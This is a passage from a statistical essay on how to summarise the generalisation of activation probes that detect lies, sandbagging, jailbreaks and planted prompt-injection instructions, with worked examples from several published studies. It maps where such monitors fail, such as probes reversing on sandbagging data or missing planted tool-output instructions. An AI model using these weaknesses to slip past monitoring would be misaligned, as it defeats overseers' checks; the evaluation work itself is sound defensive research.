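Over the six models, including HaluEval lowers the mean from 0.60 to 0.52. It also changes the order of the models, since Llama-3.2-1B is well ahead of GPT-2-Large without HaluEval and slightly behind with it. (The main table in the paper gives lower three-dataset averages than these, such as 0.532 for Qwen2-1.5B, so the two sets of results probably come from different settings.)

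Cho and colleagues openly state that they excluded HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scores about 0.99, so the information is present, but the probe's direction is nearly at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. They attribute the mismatch to HaluEval's format, in which each example combines a question, a passage and an answer. That explanation doesn't justify leaving out the failure, because a change of format is one of the things a transfer test is supposed to detect. The right angle also doesn't fully explain the reversal, since unrelated directions would more naturally give scores near 0.5.

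The TriLens detectors trained on other benchmarks all scored above 0.79 on HaluEval's question-answering part. A low column mean can therefore reflect the sources and the method as much as the target.

The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues lie between these two cases. Their mean AUROC over six test datasets was 0.916 with Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 with Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B. In their conclusion, McKenzie and colleagues describe this as robust generalisation, with a mean above 0.91. But on the Mental Health dataset, the probes did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers they were compared with. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know why, and suggest that the probes failed to learn what "high-stakes" means in that dataset.

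A mean of 0.916 is consistent with such a failure, since five datasets at 0.95 and one at 0.75 would give almost the same mean. Mental Health was also one of only two datasets that the researchers did not use to develop the probes. On the other, Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every classifier except the one based on Llama-3.3-70B. The two cleanest tests therefore gave opposite results, and the mean gives them the same weight as the four datasets used during development.

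Equal weighting also gives individual examples in small test sets more influence on the mean. The test sets range from 86 examples (MTS Dialog, which contains medical conversations) to 2,984 (Anthropic's HH-RLHF). Each dataset counts for a sixth of the mean, so one MTS example has about 35 times the influence of one HH-RLHF example. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe performance across kinds of conversation, but it makes the mean noisier than you would expect from the total number of examples.

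### Recovered accuracy and pairwise wins

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (Wagner, 2024) was an early attempt to deal with unequal targets. It collected 18 datasets from three earlier papers. For each dataset, Wagner trained probes on Llama-2-13B-chat using eight methods and ten layers, about 1,500 probes in all, and tested each probe on every dataset.

Some of the datasets are much harder than others, so Wagner reported "recovered accuracy" instead of raw accuracy. He calculated it for each target in three steps.

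1. Train probes on the target with every method and layer, and pick the one with the best accuracy on validation data.
2. Use that probe's accuracy on the test data as the reference for this target.
3. Divide the transferred probe's accuracy by the reference, and cap the result at 100%.

The cap prevents an unusually good result on one target from cancelling a bad result on another. The best probe, trained on a dataset of encyclopedia topics, recovered an average of 92.8%.

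The headline result was that 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. That figure covers only layer 13 and later, seven of the ten layers tested. Probes from the earlier layers did poorly. If none of them passed 80%, the share across all ten layers would be about 25%.

A reader objected that recovered accuracy could favour ineffective probes, because a random probe might score 100%. This would be true if each probe were compared with a probe of the same kind trained on the target, because an ineffective method would then be measured against its own poor accuracy. Wagner replied that each dataset has a single reference taken from the best probe, so a random probe would probably score poorly.

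The reply answers the objection as stated, but a probe that only guesses still scores well above zero on recovered accuracy. On a dataset with two possible answers and a reference of 99%, it recovers 51%. If the reference were 60%, it would recover 83% and pass the 80% bar. Wagner had checked that the references looked sensible, but the post gives only one of them, 99.3% for conjunctions about cities. Some of the datasets have up to five answers per question, so the score for guessing also varies between targets. Subtracting chance from both accuracies before dividing, as in the relative score above, would set the score for guessing to zero on every dataset.

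Wagner noticed another way that simple averages can be unfair. Suppose probe P, trained on a hard dataset H, scores 0.90 on E, 0.80 on F and 0.80 on G. Probe Q, trained on the easy dataset E, scores 0.85 on F, 0.85 on G and 0.50 on H. P's mean on its unseen datasets is 0.83 and Q's is 0.73, but Q is better on both of the datasets that neither probe trained on. P's mean is higher partly because it leaves out H, which P trained on.

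Wagner addressed this by comparing each pair of probes only on datasets that neither had trained on, and choosing the probe with the most wins. In the example, Q beats P. Each comparison is fair, but a count of wins ignores their size, so a probe that wins narrowly many times can beat one that is usually far better. The count also depends on which other probes are included. And because each comparison uses a slightly different group of datasets, probe A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

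Merging datasets also affects what a matrix can show. Wagner combined the plain and negated statements about cities into one dataset, and did the same with the Spanish translations and the number comparisons. The matrix therefore had no cell for transfer from plain to negated statements, where Levinstein and Herrmann had found accuracies below chance. A probe that got 95% of the plain statements and 10% of the negated ones right would have an accuracy of 52.5% on an evenly merged dataset, which is close to chance. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on *The Geometry of Truth* suggested that this merging was why its datasets transferred badly in both directions. In the researcher's own tests on a 13B model, adding negated statements to the training data usually made transfer to plain statements slightly worse.

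The 18 datasets also formed three clusters of eight, five and five, which matched the three papers they came from. Of the 306 off-diagonal cells, 96 (31%) compare two datasets from the same paper, and such datasets often share a prompt format.

### Why the minimum falls as the matrix grows

The minimum exposes failures that an average can hide, but it also picks out bad luck. Suppose that every cell has the same true score and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. The lowest measured score will usually belong to whichever cell had the most unfavourable error. The expected gap grows with the number of cells:

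| Number of cells | Expected minimum, relative to the true score |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.017 |
| 12 | −0.033 |
| 30 | −0.041 |
| 100 | −0.050 |

With 30 cells, a true score of 0.80 and a standard error of 0.02, the expected minimum is about 0.76 even if all targets are equally hard. The gap between the true score and the expected minimum is proportional to the standard error, so with an error of 0.05 the expected minimum falls to about 0.70. The gap is smaller if the errors are positively correlated, as they may be when cells share a test set.

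Small test sets can easily produce errors this large. In the experiment on five small models, a single train-test split of the role-play data gave AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the random seed. The validation set contained only about 17 honest dialogues. The experimenter therefore switched to five-fold cross-validation.

Adding a target can lower the minimum but never raise it. A researcher who tests on eight datasets is therefore likely to report a lower minimum than one who tests the same method on four, and comparing the two numbers would penalise the more thorough study. Reporting the minimum also gives researchers a strong incentive to leave out a difficult target.

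Bad labels can also distort the worst case. If a random quarter of the labels in a balanced target are wrong, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 will score only about 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.725. One carelessly labelled dataset can set the minimum for the whole matrix, but it would affect an average of 12 cells much less.

These objections are weakest when the failure is large. In the example with methods A and B, a standard error of 0.02 would lower B's expected minimum to 0.77 and A's to about 0.48, so B would still be far ahead. The five role-play probes scored at least 14 standard errors below 0.5 on sandbagging, so noise cannot explain their low scores.

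### More stable measures of the worst results

A low percentile is less sensitive than the minimum to one unlucky cell. With 30 cells, the 10th percentile is roughly the third-lowest score. Under the same assumptions as before, its expected value is about 0.027 below the true score, compared with 0.041 for the minimum, and this gap changes little as the matrix grows. In the 30 deception tests, the third-lowest score was at most 0.205, so the 10th percentile would still have revealed the reversal. However, it can miss a real failure confined to one or two cells. It is also of little use in a small matrix, since 10% of 12 cells is barely more than one.

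Another option is to average related cells first and report the lowest average. Cells can be grouped by column, by dataset pair across several models, or by dataset family. Method A's worst column mean is 0.50, so the summary still shows its failure. For method B, if the errors are independent, averaging the three cells in each column reduces the standard error from 0.02 to 0.012, and the expected lowest column mean is only about 0.012 below the true score. The improvement will be smaller if cells in the same column share test examples. In the deception experiment, the score for role-play to sandbagging averages 0.21 across the five models, which describes the failure better than the single lowest score of 0.157.

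If the groups are families, they have to separate the statements the probe gets wrong from those it gets right. If the probe reverses negated statements and the researcher puts plain and negated statements in the same family, the family mean will hide the reversal just as a merged dataset does.

A researcher who wants to report one worst cell can split each test set in half, use one half to find the lowest-scoring cell, and report that cell's score on the other half. If the halves share no near-duplicates, this score is a fair estimate for that cell because the noise that influenced its selection doesn't affect the second half. Another cell may still be worse, since noise in the first half can change which cell scores lowest.

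## Leaving one dataset out, and pooling or averaging the results

A transfer matrix tests probes that were each trained on a single dataset. But a company that wants a lie detector will probably train it on every dataset it has, then run it on text from somewhere else. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing imitates this, but its scores are harder to combine than they seem because they come from several different probes.

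### The procedure

With K datasets, a researcher runs LODO as follows.

1. Merge datasets that are really one source. Fomin started with 18 datasets and merged Gandalf, which has 114 prompts, into Mosscap, because both try to extract a secret password and use the same system prompt. That left 17.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train one probe on all the others together. Use only those datasets to scale the activations and to choose the layer, the regularisation and the threshold. Hinduja and colleagues state the rule strictly: the held-out dataset contributes no statistics and no validation signals.
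4. Score every example in the held-out dataset, and save each score with its label and the dataset's name.
5. Put the dataset back, set the next one aside, and repeat until each has had its turn.

With K datasets, leaving one out at a time requires training K probes, as a transfer matrix does, but gives K scores instead of K(K − 1). For 17 datasets, that is 17 scores instead of 272. Statisticians who combine medical studies also use the transfer matrix's pairwise design, which *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods* (2015) calls "leave-one-in" validation. *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms* (Bernau, Riester and colleagues, 2014) found that ordinary cross-validation gives higher accuracies than testing across studies and can rank algorithms differently.

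A toy example shows why a target's column in the matrix does not determine its LODO score. Let y be +1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and suppose each activation vector has two entries. In dataset A the activations are (y, 2y), so the second entry is a shortcut. In dataset B they are (y, −2y), so the shortcut has the opposite sign. In dataset C the first entry is y and the second is +1 or −1 at random.

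A probe that uses the difference between the class averages gets weights proportional to (1, 2) when trained on A. On C, it gives deceptive texts scores of 3 or −1 and honest texts scores of 1 or −3, so its AUROC is 0.75. The probe trained on B also has an AUROC of 0.75 on C. If A and B are equally large and the researcher trains a probe on both together, the shortcuts cancel, and the new probe has an AUROC of 1.00 on C. If B had instead contained the same shortcut as A, the combined probe and both single-source probes would all have an AUROC of 0.75 on C.

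Training a probe on varied data can make it much more accurate on new datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone and got an average accuracy of 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on 41 datasets from other kinds of task raised the average on the same eight to 69.2%. Variety mattered more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

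### Training on the target as well

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of training on data closer to the target. They first left out every dataset with the target's type of task, then only the target dataset, and finally no dataset, so the training data included the target's own training examples. They used new examples for every test.

| Left out of training | Logistic regression, mean accuracy | Difference-of-means probe, mean accuracy | Logistic regression on XSum |
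|---|---|---|---|
| The target's whole task type | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.0% |
| The target only | 71.4% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| Nothing | 79.1% | 71.6% | 90.2% |

The last row isn't a transfer test, because a probe trained on examples from the target dataset can use that dataset's shortcuts. This can matter a lot, as with XSum, a dataset of news summaries. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for datasets of this kind, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style.

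Including the target dataset in training also changes which probe looks better. Logistic regression leads by 7.4 points when training includes the target, but trails by 1.2 points when training excludes the target's entire task type. Training one probe on all the datasets and reporting its average on new examples from them would therefore favor logistic regression, even though it did worse on unfamiliar tasks.

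### Four models, 17 datasets

LODO comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies models that must work on unfamiliar kinds of data. Fomin applied it to probes for malicious prompts and compared the results with five-fold cross-validation. The AUROCs below are calculated from the pooled predictions of all folds.

| Model | Cross-validation | LODO | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
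| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(A point is 0.01. The last gap should be about 16.9 according to the AUROCs beside it, which is more than rounding can explain.)

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe puts an estimated 0.4% of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8% under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, 22 times as many. An ordinary held-out test set didn't reveal the higher error rate either. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on that set, which contained new examples from datasets that the probe had trained on.

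Six datasets have official test splits, so official-split and LODO accuracy can be compared for each. Accuracy on jayavibhav was 94.5% on the official split and 69.1% under LODO. For Mosscap it was 99.5% and 79.4%. The gap was much smaller for safeguard, at 97.9% and 96.7%. The two tests use different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate.

LODO accuracy on the same dataset can vary widely between models. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of an agent's tools, it was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. With the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer.

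Fomin tested three classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B: logistic regression on raw activations, logistic regression on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and a small neural network (MLP). The table gives their LODO accuracies at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | Raw | SAE | MLP | Malicious | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 63.1% | 26.1% | 60.1% | 95% | 15,000 |
| jayavibhav | 69.1% | 76.6% | 75.6% | 50% | 10,000 |
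| deepset | 77.7% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 37% | 546 |
| qualifire | 77.8% | 76.5% | 77.8% | 40% | 5,000 |
| WildJailbreak | 78.6% | 80.7% | 79.6% | 91% | 2,210 |
| safeguard | 96.7% | 95.7% | 97.4% | 30% | 8,236 |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 36.2% | 44.8% | 100% | 400 |
| yanismiraoui | 55.8% | 41.9% | 45.6% | 100% | 1,034 |
| LLMail | 71.4% | 58.4% | 45.8% | 100% | 9,998 |
| Mosscap | 79.4% | 65.2% | 84.4% | 100% | 10,114 |
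| AdvBench | 90.8% | 92.9% | 97.1% | 100% | 520 |
| InjecAgent | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100% | 1,054 |
| Enron | 82.6% | 85.7% | 81.1% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 10k_prompts | 92.4% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 0% | 9,924 |
| SoftAge | 95.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 1,001 |
| OpenOrca | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 0% | 9,997 |
| Dolly | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0% | 10,000 |

### Weighting by examples or by datasets

If dataset i has nᵢ examples and accuracy aᵢ, there are two natural averages:

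weighted by examples = (n₁a₁ + … + n_K a_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K)

weighted by datasets = (a₁ + … + a_K) / K

Fomin reports both, along with the pooled AUROC.

| Summary | Raw | SAE | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy weighted by examples | 81.8% | 74.5% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy weighted by datasets | 80.6% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 | 0.841 |

The raw probe is best on all three summaries. The MLP beats the SAE classifier by 5.6 points on the first and 3.3 on the second, and the two are almost tied on the third. Much of the disagreement between the two averages comes from BIPIA, where the SAE classifier does very badly. BIPIA supplies 14% of the prompts but is only one of 17 datasets. Without it, the example-weighted accuracies are 85.0% for the raw probe, 82.5% for the SAE classifier and 83.4% for the MLP, so the MLP's lead over the SAE classifier shrinks to 0.9 points.

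For the raw probe, the two averages are close. Fomin takes this as confirmation that large datasets do not dominate the results, but it is weaker evidence than that, because the averages agree whenever accuracy is uncorrelated with dataset size. Here, both a large dataset (BIPIA) and two small ones (HarmBench and yanismiraoui) lower accuracy.

Dataset sizes are also partly a choice. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts, although Mosscap, which consists of password attacks, contains 224,000. If the test had included all of Mosscap and each classifier's accuracy on it had stayed the same, the average weighted by examples would be 80.2% for the raw probe and 83.0% for the MLP. Changing the number of Mosscap prompts sampled would therefore be enough to reverse the ranking.

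Weighting every example equally makes sense if the collection resembles the traffic the probe will run on, but public datasets gathered for research rarely do. Weighting every dataset equally describes performance on a typical source, but the result then depends on what counts as one source. If Gandalf had remained separate, its 114 prompts would have counted as much as BIPIA's 15,000. A company that knows its traffic can use its own weights, such as 70% email and 30% code.

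### When a relative stays in the training data

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation removes the target dataset from training but keeps the datasets that resemble it. Fomin measured the influence of these similar datasets with a leave-one-category-out test, which removes a whole category of datasets from training and then tests the probe on that category.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the category left out |
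|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Planted instructions (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

(The middle column doesn't quite match the accuracies above, so this test probably used slightly different settings.)

AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for help with something harmful, and their activations are unusually similar. Under LODO, one is always in the training data when the other is the target. Removing both from training lowers accuracy on them by 26.5 points, even though they contain only 920 of the benchmark's 105,000 prompts, so the loss has little to do with the amount of training data. Accuracy on AdvBench must have depended on training with HarmBench. If the remaining 44.6% accuracy counts every prompt equally,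 accuracy on AdvBench fell from about 91% to at most 79%, even if the probe missed every HarmBench prompt.

The LODO result for AdvBench is therefore evidence that the probe can detect direct harmful requests in a new collection after training on another collection of them, but not that it can detect them without having seen any. Fomin acknowledges that when datasets share a methodology, LODO understates how much performance drops in real use.

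However, datasets that share a category name do not reliably help each other, and adding a related dataset to the training data can make a probe worse. Accuracy on the two jailbreak datasets fell by only one point when both were left out of training, and accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of planted instructions were left out. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added another dataset of news summaries to the training data, which lowered the difference-of-means probe's accuracy on XSum from 75.8% to 67.7%.

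The failure on harmful requests barely shows in the overall averages. Leaving out categories instead of datasets lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points. Accuracy on harmful requests fell by 26.5 points, but they make up so little of the benchmark that this accounts for only about 0.2 of the 2.6 points. Weighting the four categories equally gives an average fall of 8.0 points.

### Pooled AUROC and mean AUROC

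Pooling the datasets gives the same accuracy as averaging each dataset's accuracy weighted by its number of examples. Pooled AUROC can differ from the average AUROC because pooling adds pairs in which the positive and negative examples come from different datasets.

Suppose two datasets each contain one positive and one negative. The probe scores them 0.9 and 0.6 in the first dataset, and 0.4 and 0.1 in the second. The positive ranks above the negative in each dataset, so the mean AUROC is 1.0. Pooling gives four positive-negative pairs, one of which is in the wrong order because the second dataset's positive (0.4) scores below the first dataset's negative (0.6). The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75.

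Pooling can also raise the score. Suppose two datasets have 100 examples each, 90% positive in one and 10% positive in the other, and a probe gives every text in the first a score of 0.8 and every text in the second 0.2. The probe cannot tell positives from negatives within either dataset, so the mean AUROC is 0.5. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pooled pairs:

- 90 × 90 = 8,100 are in the right order.
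- 90 × 10 + 10 × 90 = 1,800 are ties, which count half.
- 10 × 10 = 100 are in the wrong order.

The pooled AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90, all of it from recognising which dataset a text belongs to.

Both examples follow from one formula. Let Pᵢ and Nᵢ be the numbers of positives and negatives in dataset i, P and N the totals, and Aᵢⱼ the probability that a positive from dataset i outscores a negative from dataset j, with ties counting half. Then

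pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Pᵢ × Nⱼ) / (P × N) × Aᵢⱼ

Only the terms with i = j compare texts from the same dataset, and they cover about 2% of the pairs in Fomin's benchmark. Another 34% compare a prompt from a malicious-only dataset with one from a harmless-only dataset, such as a HarmBench request with an Enron email. The pooled AUROC of 0.912 therefore measures almost entirely how well the scores separate malicious prompts in one dataset from harmless prompts in another.

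Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, report a real case in which pooling lowered a score. Their text classifier had AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87 in four folds, an average of 0.92, but the pooled AUROC was 0.80 because the classifiers from different folds produced scores on different scales. They recommend averaging because researchers who report AUROC usually care about ranking, not calibration. They also found that WEKA, a popular program, pooled in one of its interfaces and averaged in another, so two people with the same data could report different numbers without knowing why.

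The bias can be systematic. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) point out in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that when a held-out fold contains more positives, the training data contain fewer, so the classifier assigns the positive class a lower probability. If ten positives and ten negatives cannot be separated by any feature, and one example is left out at a time, the best a classifier can do is output the share of positives in its training data. This share is 9/19 when the left-out example is positive and 10/19 when it is negative. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the pooled AUROC is 0 even though the data contain no signal. In simulations with ten folds and random data, Parker and colleagues saw pooled AUROCs below 0.3.

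LODO could produce the same bias on a larger scale because it removes whole single-class datasets. Leaving out Mosscap lowers the malicious share of Fomin's training data from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Dolly raises it to 52%. Fomin weights the two classes equally in training, which should remove most of this effect. A LODO study without this weighting could report a pooled AUROC that is too low for reasons unrelated to transfer.

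A medical study shows the opposite error. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% from the other. On new X-rays, the network's AUROC was 0.931 when the two systems were pooled, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when they were scored separately. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. On X-rays from a third system, which was not used in training, the network's AUROC was 0.815.

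Zech and colleagues then resampled the training data to control the pneumonia rates. When the rates differed tenfold between the two systems, the pooled score was higher than when they were equal, but the score at the third system did not improve. The network had learned to use the hospital as a clue, which raised the pooled score.

Fomin's SAE classifier has a mean AUROC of 0.867 over the mixed datasets and a lower pooled AUROC of 0.838, though the settings differed slightly.

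Pooling suits a monitor that applies one threshold to every source. It also tends to give a less noisy estimate when folds are small, and it is the only option when each fold contains one example. But a pooled LODO score combines the outputs of K different probes, and nobody would deploy them all. When Fomin compared the SAE classifier's feature weights in each fold with those from training on all the data, the rank correlation averaged 0.89 but fell as low as 0.64. Some differences in score level may therefore come from the probes rather than the datasets. To test whether one threshold will work, a researcher can hold out several datasets at once, score them with the same probe, and pool those scores.

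### Datasets with only one label

A mean AUROC can include only the datasets that contain both labels. In Fomin's benchmark, these are six of the 17 datasets, with 39% of the prompts. HarmBench, which has the lowest accuracy, is left out. Forman and Scholz warn that some software silently skips such cases or enters a zero. Six AUROCs averaging 0.85 and 11 zeros would give a mean of 0.30, which someone would probably notice. A single zero among 17 scores might be mistaken for a bad result.

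Accuracy covers all the datasets, but its average mixes detection rates on malicious-only datasets with the share of prompts correctly passed on harmless-only ones, so it depends on how many of each the researcher collected. On this benchmark, a probe that flags everything would have an accuracy of 47% weighted by prompts and 55% weighted by datasets. Averaging the two types separately is more informative:

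| Mean LODO accuracy | Raw | SAE | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six malicious-only datasets | 73.2% | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| Five harmless-only datasets | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

The classifiers raise false alarms at nearly the same rate on these datasets and differ mainly in how many attacks they catch, but none of the three overall summaries shows this.

Single-class datasets also affect the gap between cross-validation and LODO. Cross-validation accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a group's gap can be no larger than its LODO error rate. For the raw probe, weighting by prompts, these limits are:

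| Datasets | LODO accuracy | Largest possible gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 93.2% | 6.8 |
| Malicious only | 75.4% | 24.6 |
| Mixed | 74.1% | 25.9 |
| Mixed, without BIPIA | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| All 17 | 81.8% | 18.2 |

Harmless-only datasets reduce the overall gap because the probe classifies most of their prompts correctly under either test. Leaving them out makes the gap larger, and adding more would make it smaller without changing how well the probe detects attacks.

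Fomin reports an accuracy gap of 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is good evidence that single-class datasets are not the only cause of the problem. This gap cannot be compared directly with the headline gap of 8.4 points, which is in AUROC. With BIPIA included, the reported accuracy gap is 41.1 points, which is impossible for the raw probe in the main results. The 41.1 figure may come from another layer, since accuracy on BIPIA falls to 14.2% at layer 25. Dropping single-class datasets from the average leaves them in the training data, where they still reward a probe for recognising the source of a prompt.

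A researcher who wants an AUROC for a malicious-only dataset can pair it with harmless prompts that she also kept out of training. The choice of harmless prompts then matters as much as the choice of malicious dataset. Pairing HarmBench with Enron emails would mostly test whether the probe can tell a short request from an email. Pairing HarmBench with harmless requests of similar length and topic would be a much better test of whether the probe detects harmful intent.

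## One published set of results summarised in several ways

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studies how typing errors affect probes for malicious prompts. It also reports the accuracy of five probe designs on every dataset in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests, using prompts without added errors. Anyone can therefore recalculate the summary scores, and the top-scoring design changes several times depending on the summary used.

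All five designs use activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

- Linear applies a linear classifier to the activation at the end of the user's message.
- Mean Linear does the same with the average activation of the last 16 tokens.
- MLP runs a small neural network on every token of the message and averages the results.
- Attention uses a weighted average instead, and learns which tokens should get more weight.
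- MultiMax has ten scoring heads and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, designed it so that a long harmless text would not dilute the signal from a short harmful passage.

The 29 datasets include all the sources in Fomin's benchmark and contain 168,440 prompts, 32% of them malicious. Seven datasets are mixed, nine contain only malicious prompts and 13 contain only harmless ones.

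The first four rows below are David and colleagues' own figures. The other six are calculated here from their accuracies on each dataset at a threshold of 0.5. As a check, weighting those accuracies by the number of prompts reproduces all five published averages in the fourth row. All figures except the AUROCs are percentages.

| Summary | Linear | Mean Linear | MLP | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
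| Pooled AUROC, mixed datasets | 0.796 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.810 | 0.839 |
| Mean AUROC, mixed datasets | 0.814 | 0.863 | 0.844 | 0.918 | 0.879 |
| Mean TPR at 1% FPR, mixed datasets | 38.9 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 46.3 | 44.3 |
| Accuracy weighted by prompts | 77.5 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Mean accuracy, all 29 datasets | 76.9 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 81.3 | 79.6 |
| Mean accuracy, mixed datasets | 68.9 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
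| Mean accuracy, malicious-only datasets | 81.3 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| Mean accuracy, harmless-only datasets | 78.1 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Lowest accuracy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Lowest accuracy without APIGen-MT | 7.3 | 22.2 | 0.2 | 22.7 | 6.6 |

David and colleagues' main LODO table summarises the results in three ways, and a different probe scores highest on each. Mean Linear has the highest pooled AUROC, Attention the highest mean AUROC, and MultiMax the highest weighted accuracy.

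### Scores that are not comparable across folds

The Attention probe's AUROC is 0.108 lower when computed on the seven mixed datasets pooled than when averaged across them, and the MLP probe's is 0.097 lower. The Linear and Mean Linear probes each drop by 0.018. David and colleagues conclude that non-linear probes still rank prompts well within a dataset, but that their scores are not on the same scale across folds.

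The figures fit this explanation, though MultiMax is also non-linear and loses only 0.040. The two linear designs were also trained differently, with up to 1,000 passes over standardised activations, while the other three had up to five passes over unstandardised activations. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

BIPIA probably also affects the result, because it supplies nearly half of the malicious prompts in the pool. If a probe gives these prompts low scores, they rank below harmless prompts from the other six datasets, and about 88% of the pairs in the pool are from different datasets. MultiMax and Mean Linear have the highest accuracies on BIPIA (58.5% and 55.5%) and the highest pooled AUROCs, while MLP is lowest on both measures. Mean Linear's win may therefore depend a good deal on the decision to include 15,000 prompts from BIPIA.

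Averaging the AUROCs avoids that problem, but each mixed dataset then counts for a seventh of the mean, including AgentDojo, which is 99% malicious and so has only about 50 harmless prompts. AgentDojo's TPR at a 1% FPR is even less reliable than its AUROC, because 1% of 50 prompts is half a prompt.

### Counting prompts or counting datasets

MultiMax scores 1.2 points higher than Attention when every prompt counts equally, but 1.7 points lower when each of the 29 datasets counts equally. Most of this reversal comes from two datasets. MultiMax is 21.8 points better on BIPIA, which has 9% of the prompts, and Attention is 49.5 points better on InjecAgent, which has 0.6%.

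David and colleagues give two reasons for not reporting an unweighted mean accuracy. The datasets range from 25 to 15,000 prompts, so they argue that sampling noise in the smallest would dominate the mean. They also argue that the mean has no clear interpretation as performance on a population of prompts. (Fomin, one of the three authors, reported both averages in his earlier study.)

The argument about noise is weak here. The smallest dataset, Scam, has 25 prompts, so the standard error of its accuracy is at most 10 points, which becomes about 0.3 points in the mean over 29 datasets. With the sampling error of the other 28 datasets included, the standard error of each design's mean is at most about 0.4 points if the prompts are independent. Without Scam and Gandalf, the next smallest, Attention still leads MultiMax by 79.9% to 78.4%. According to the paper's list of datasets, these two were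 merged into larger ones for LODO, but the results show them separately. Attention would also stay first if they were merged.

A stronger objection to the unweighted mean is that Attention's lead depends on two closely related datasets. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an agent's tools can feed it planted instructions, and Attention does about 49 points better than MultiMax on each. Leaving either one out of the average produces a tie, and leaving out both puts MultiMax ahead, 84.2% to 82.4%. A researcher who had decided in advance to count the two as one family would also have found a tie, at 81.8%.

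The second argument is right about the unweighted mean, but the population behind the weighted average is also artificial. David and colleagues sampled 10,000 of OpenOrca's roughly three million examples and 15,000 of BIPIA's more than 100,000, to keep training manageable and stop any dataset from dominating. If they had capped every dataset at 5,000 and the accuracy on each had stayed the same, Attention would have had the higher weighted average, 82.3% to 81.4%.

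The weighted average is also sensitive to single datasets. Removing BIPIA or the Enron emails from the average puts Attention first, though in the case of Enron by only 0.1 points. Removing xLAM, a set of harmless requests for an assistant that can call software functions, puts MLP first with 82.3%. MultiMax stays first if any one of the other 26 is removed. (These calculations change only the average, since the removed dataset still helped to train the other probes.)

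A probe that never flags anything gets a weighted accuracy of 67.6% on this collection, only 14.5 points below the winning score of 82.1%.

### What a threshold of 0.5 does to each design

David and colleagues use a fixed threshold because they want to know how a probe would perform on new data if nobody recalibrated it. A threshold of 0.5 needs no information from the left-out dataset. They argue that tuning the threshold for each dataset would test the probe and its calibration together.

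This is a good reason to use a source threshold, but it doesn't have to be 0.5. A threshold that flags 1% of the harmless training prompts would meet the same condition, and its value could differ between designs. The accuracies therefore compare five designs at one setting, which may suit some of them better than others.

On the mixed datasets, Attention and MLP both have a mean accuracy of 77.0%, while their mean AUROCs are 0.918 and 0.844. Attention ranks the prompts better, but its accuracy at this threshold is no higher than MLP's.

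On BIPIA, Attention's accuracy is 36.7%. Since 95% of the prompts are malicious, it catches at most 39% of the malicious ones. Its AUROC there must still be at least about 0.78, because the AUROCs for the seven datasets have a mean of 0.918 and a standard deviation of 0.057. Attention therefore ranks the BIPIA prompts fairly well, and much of its failure comes from where the threshold falls.

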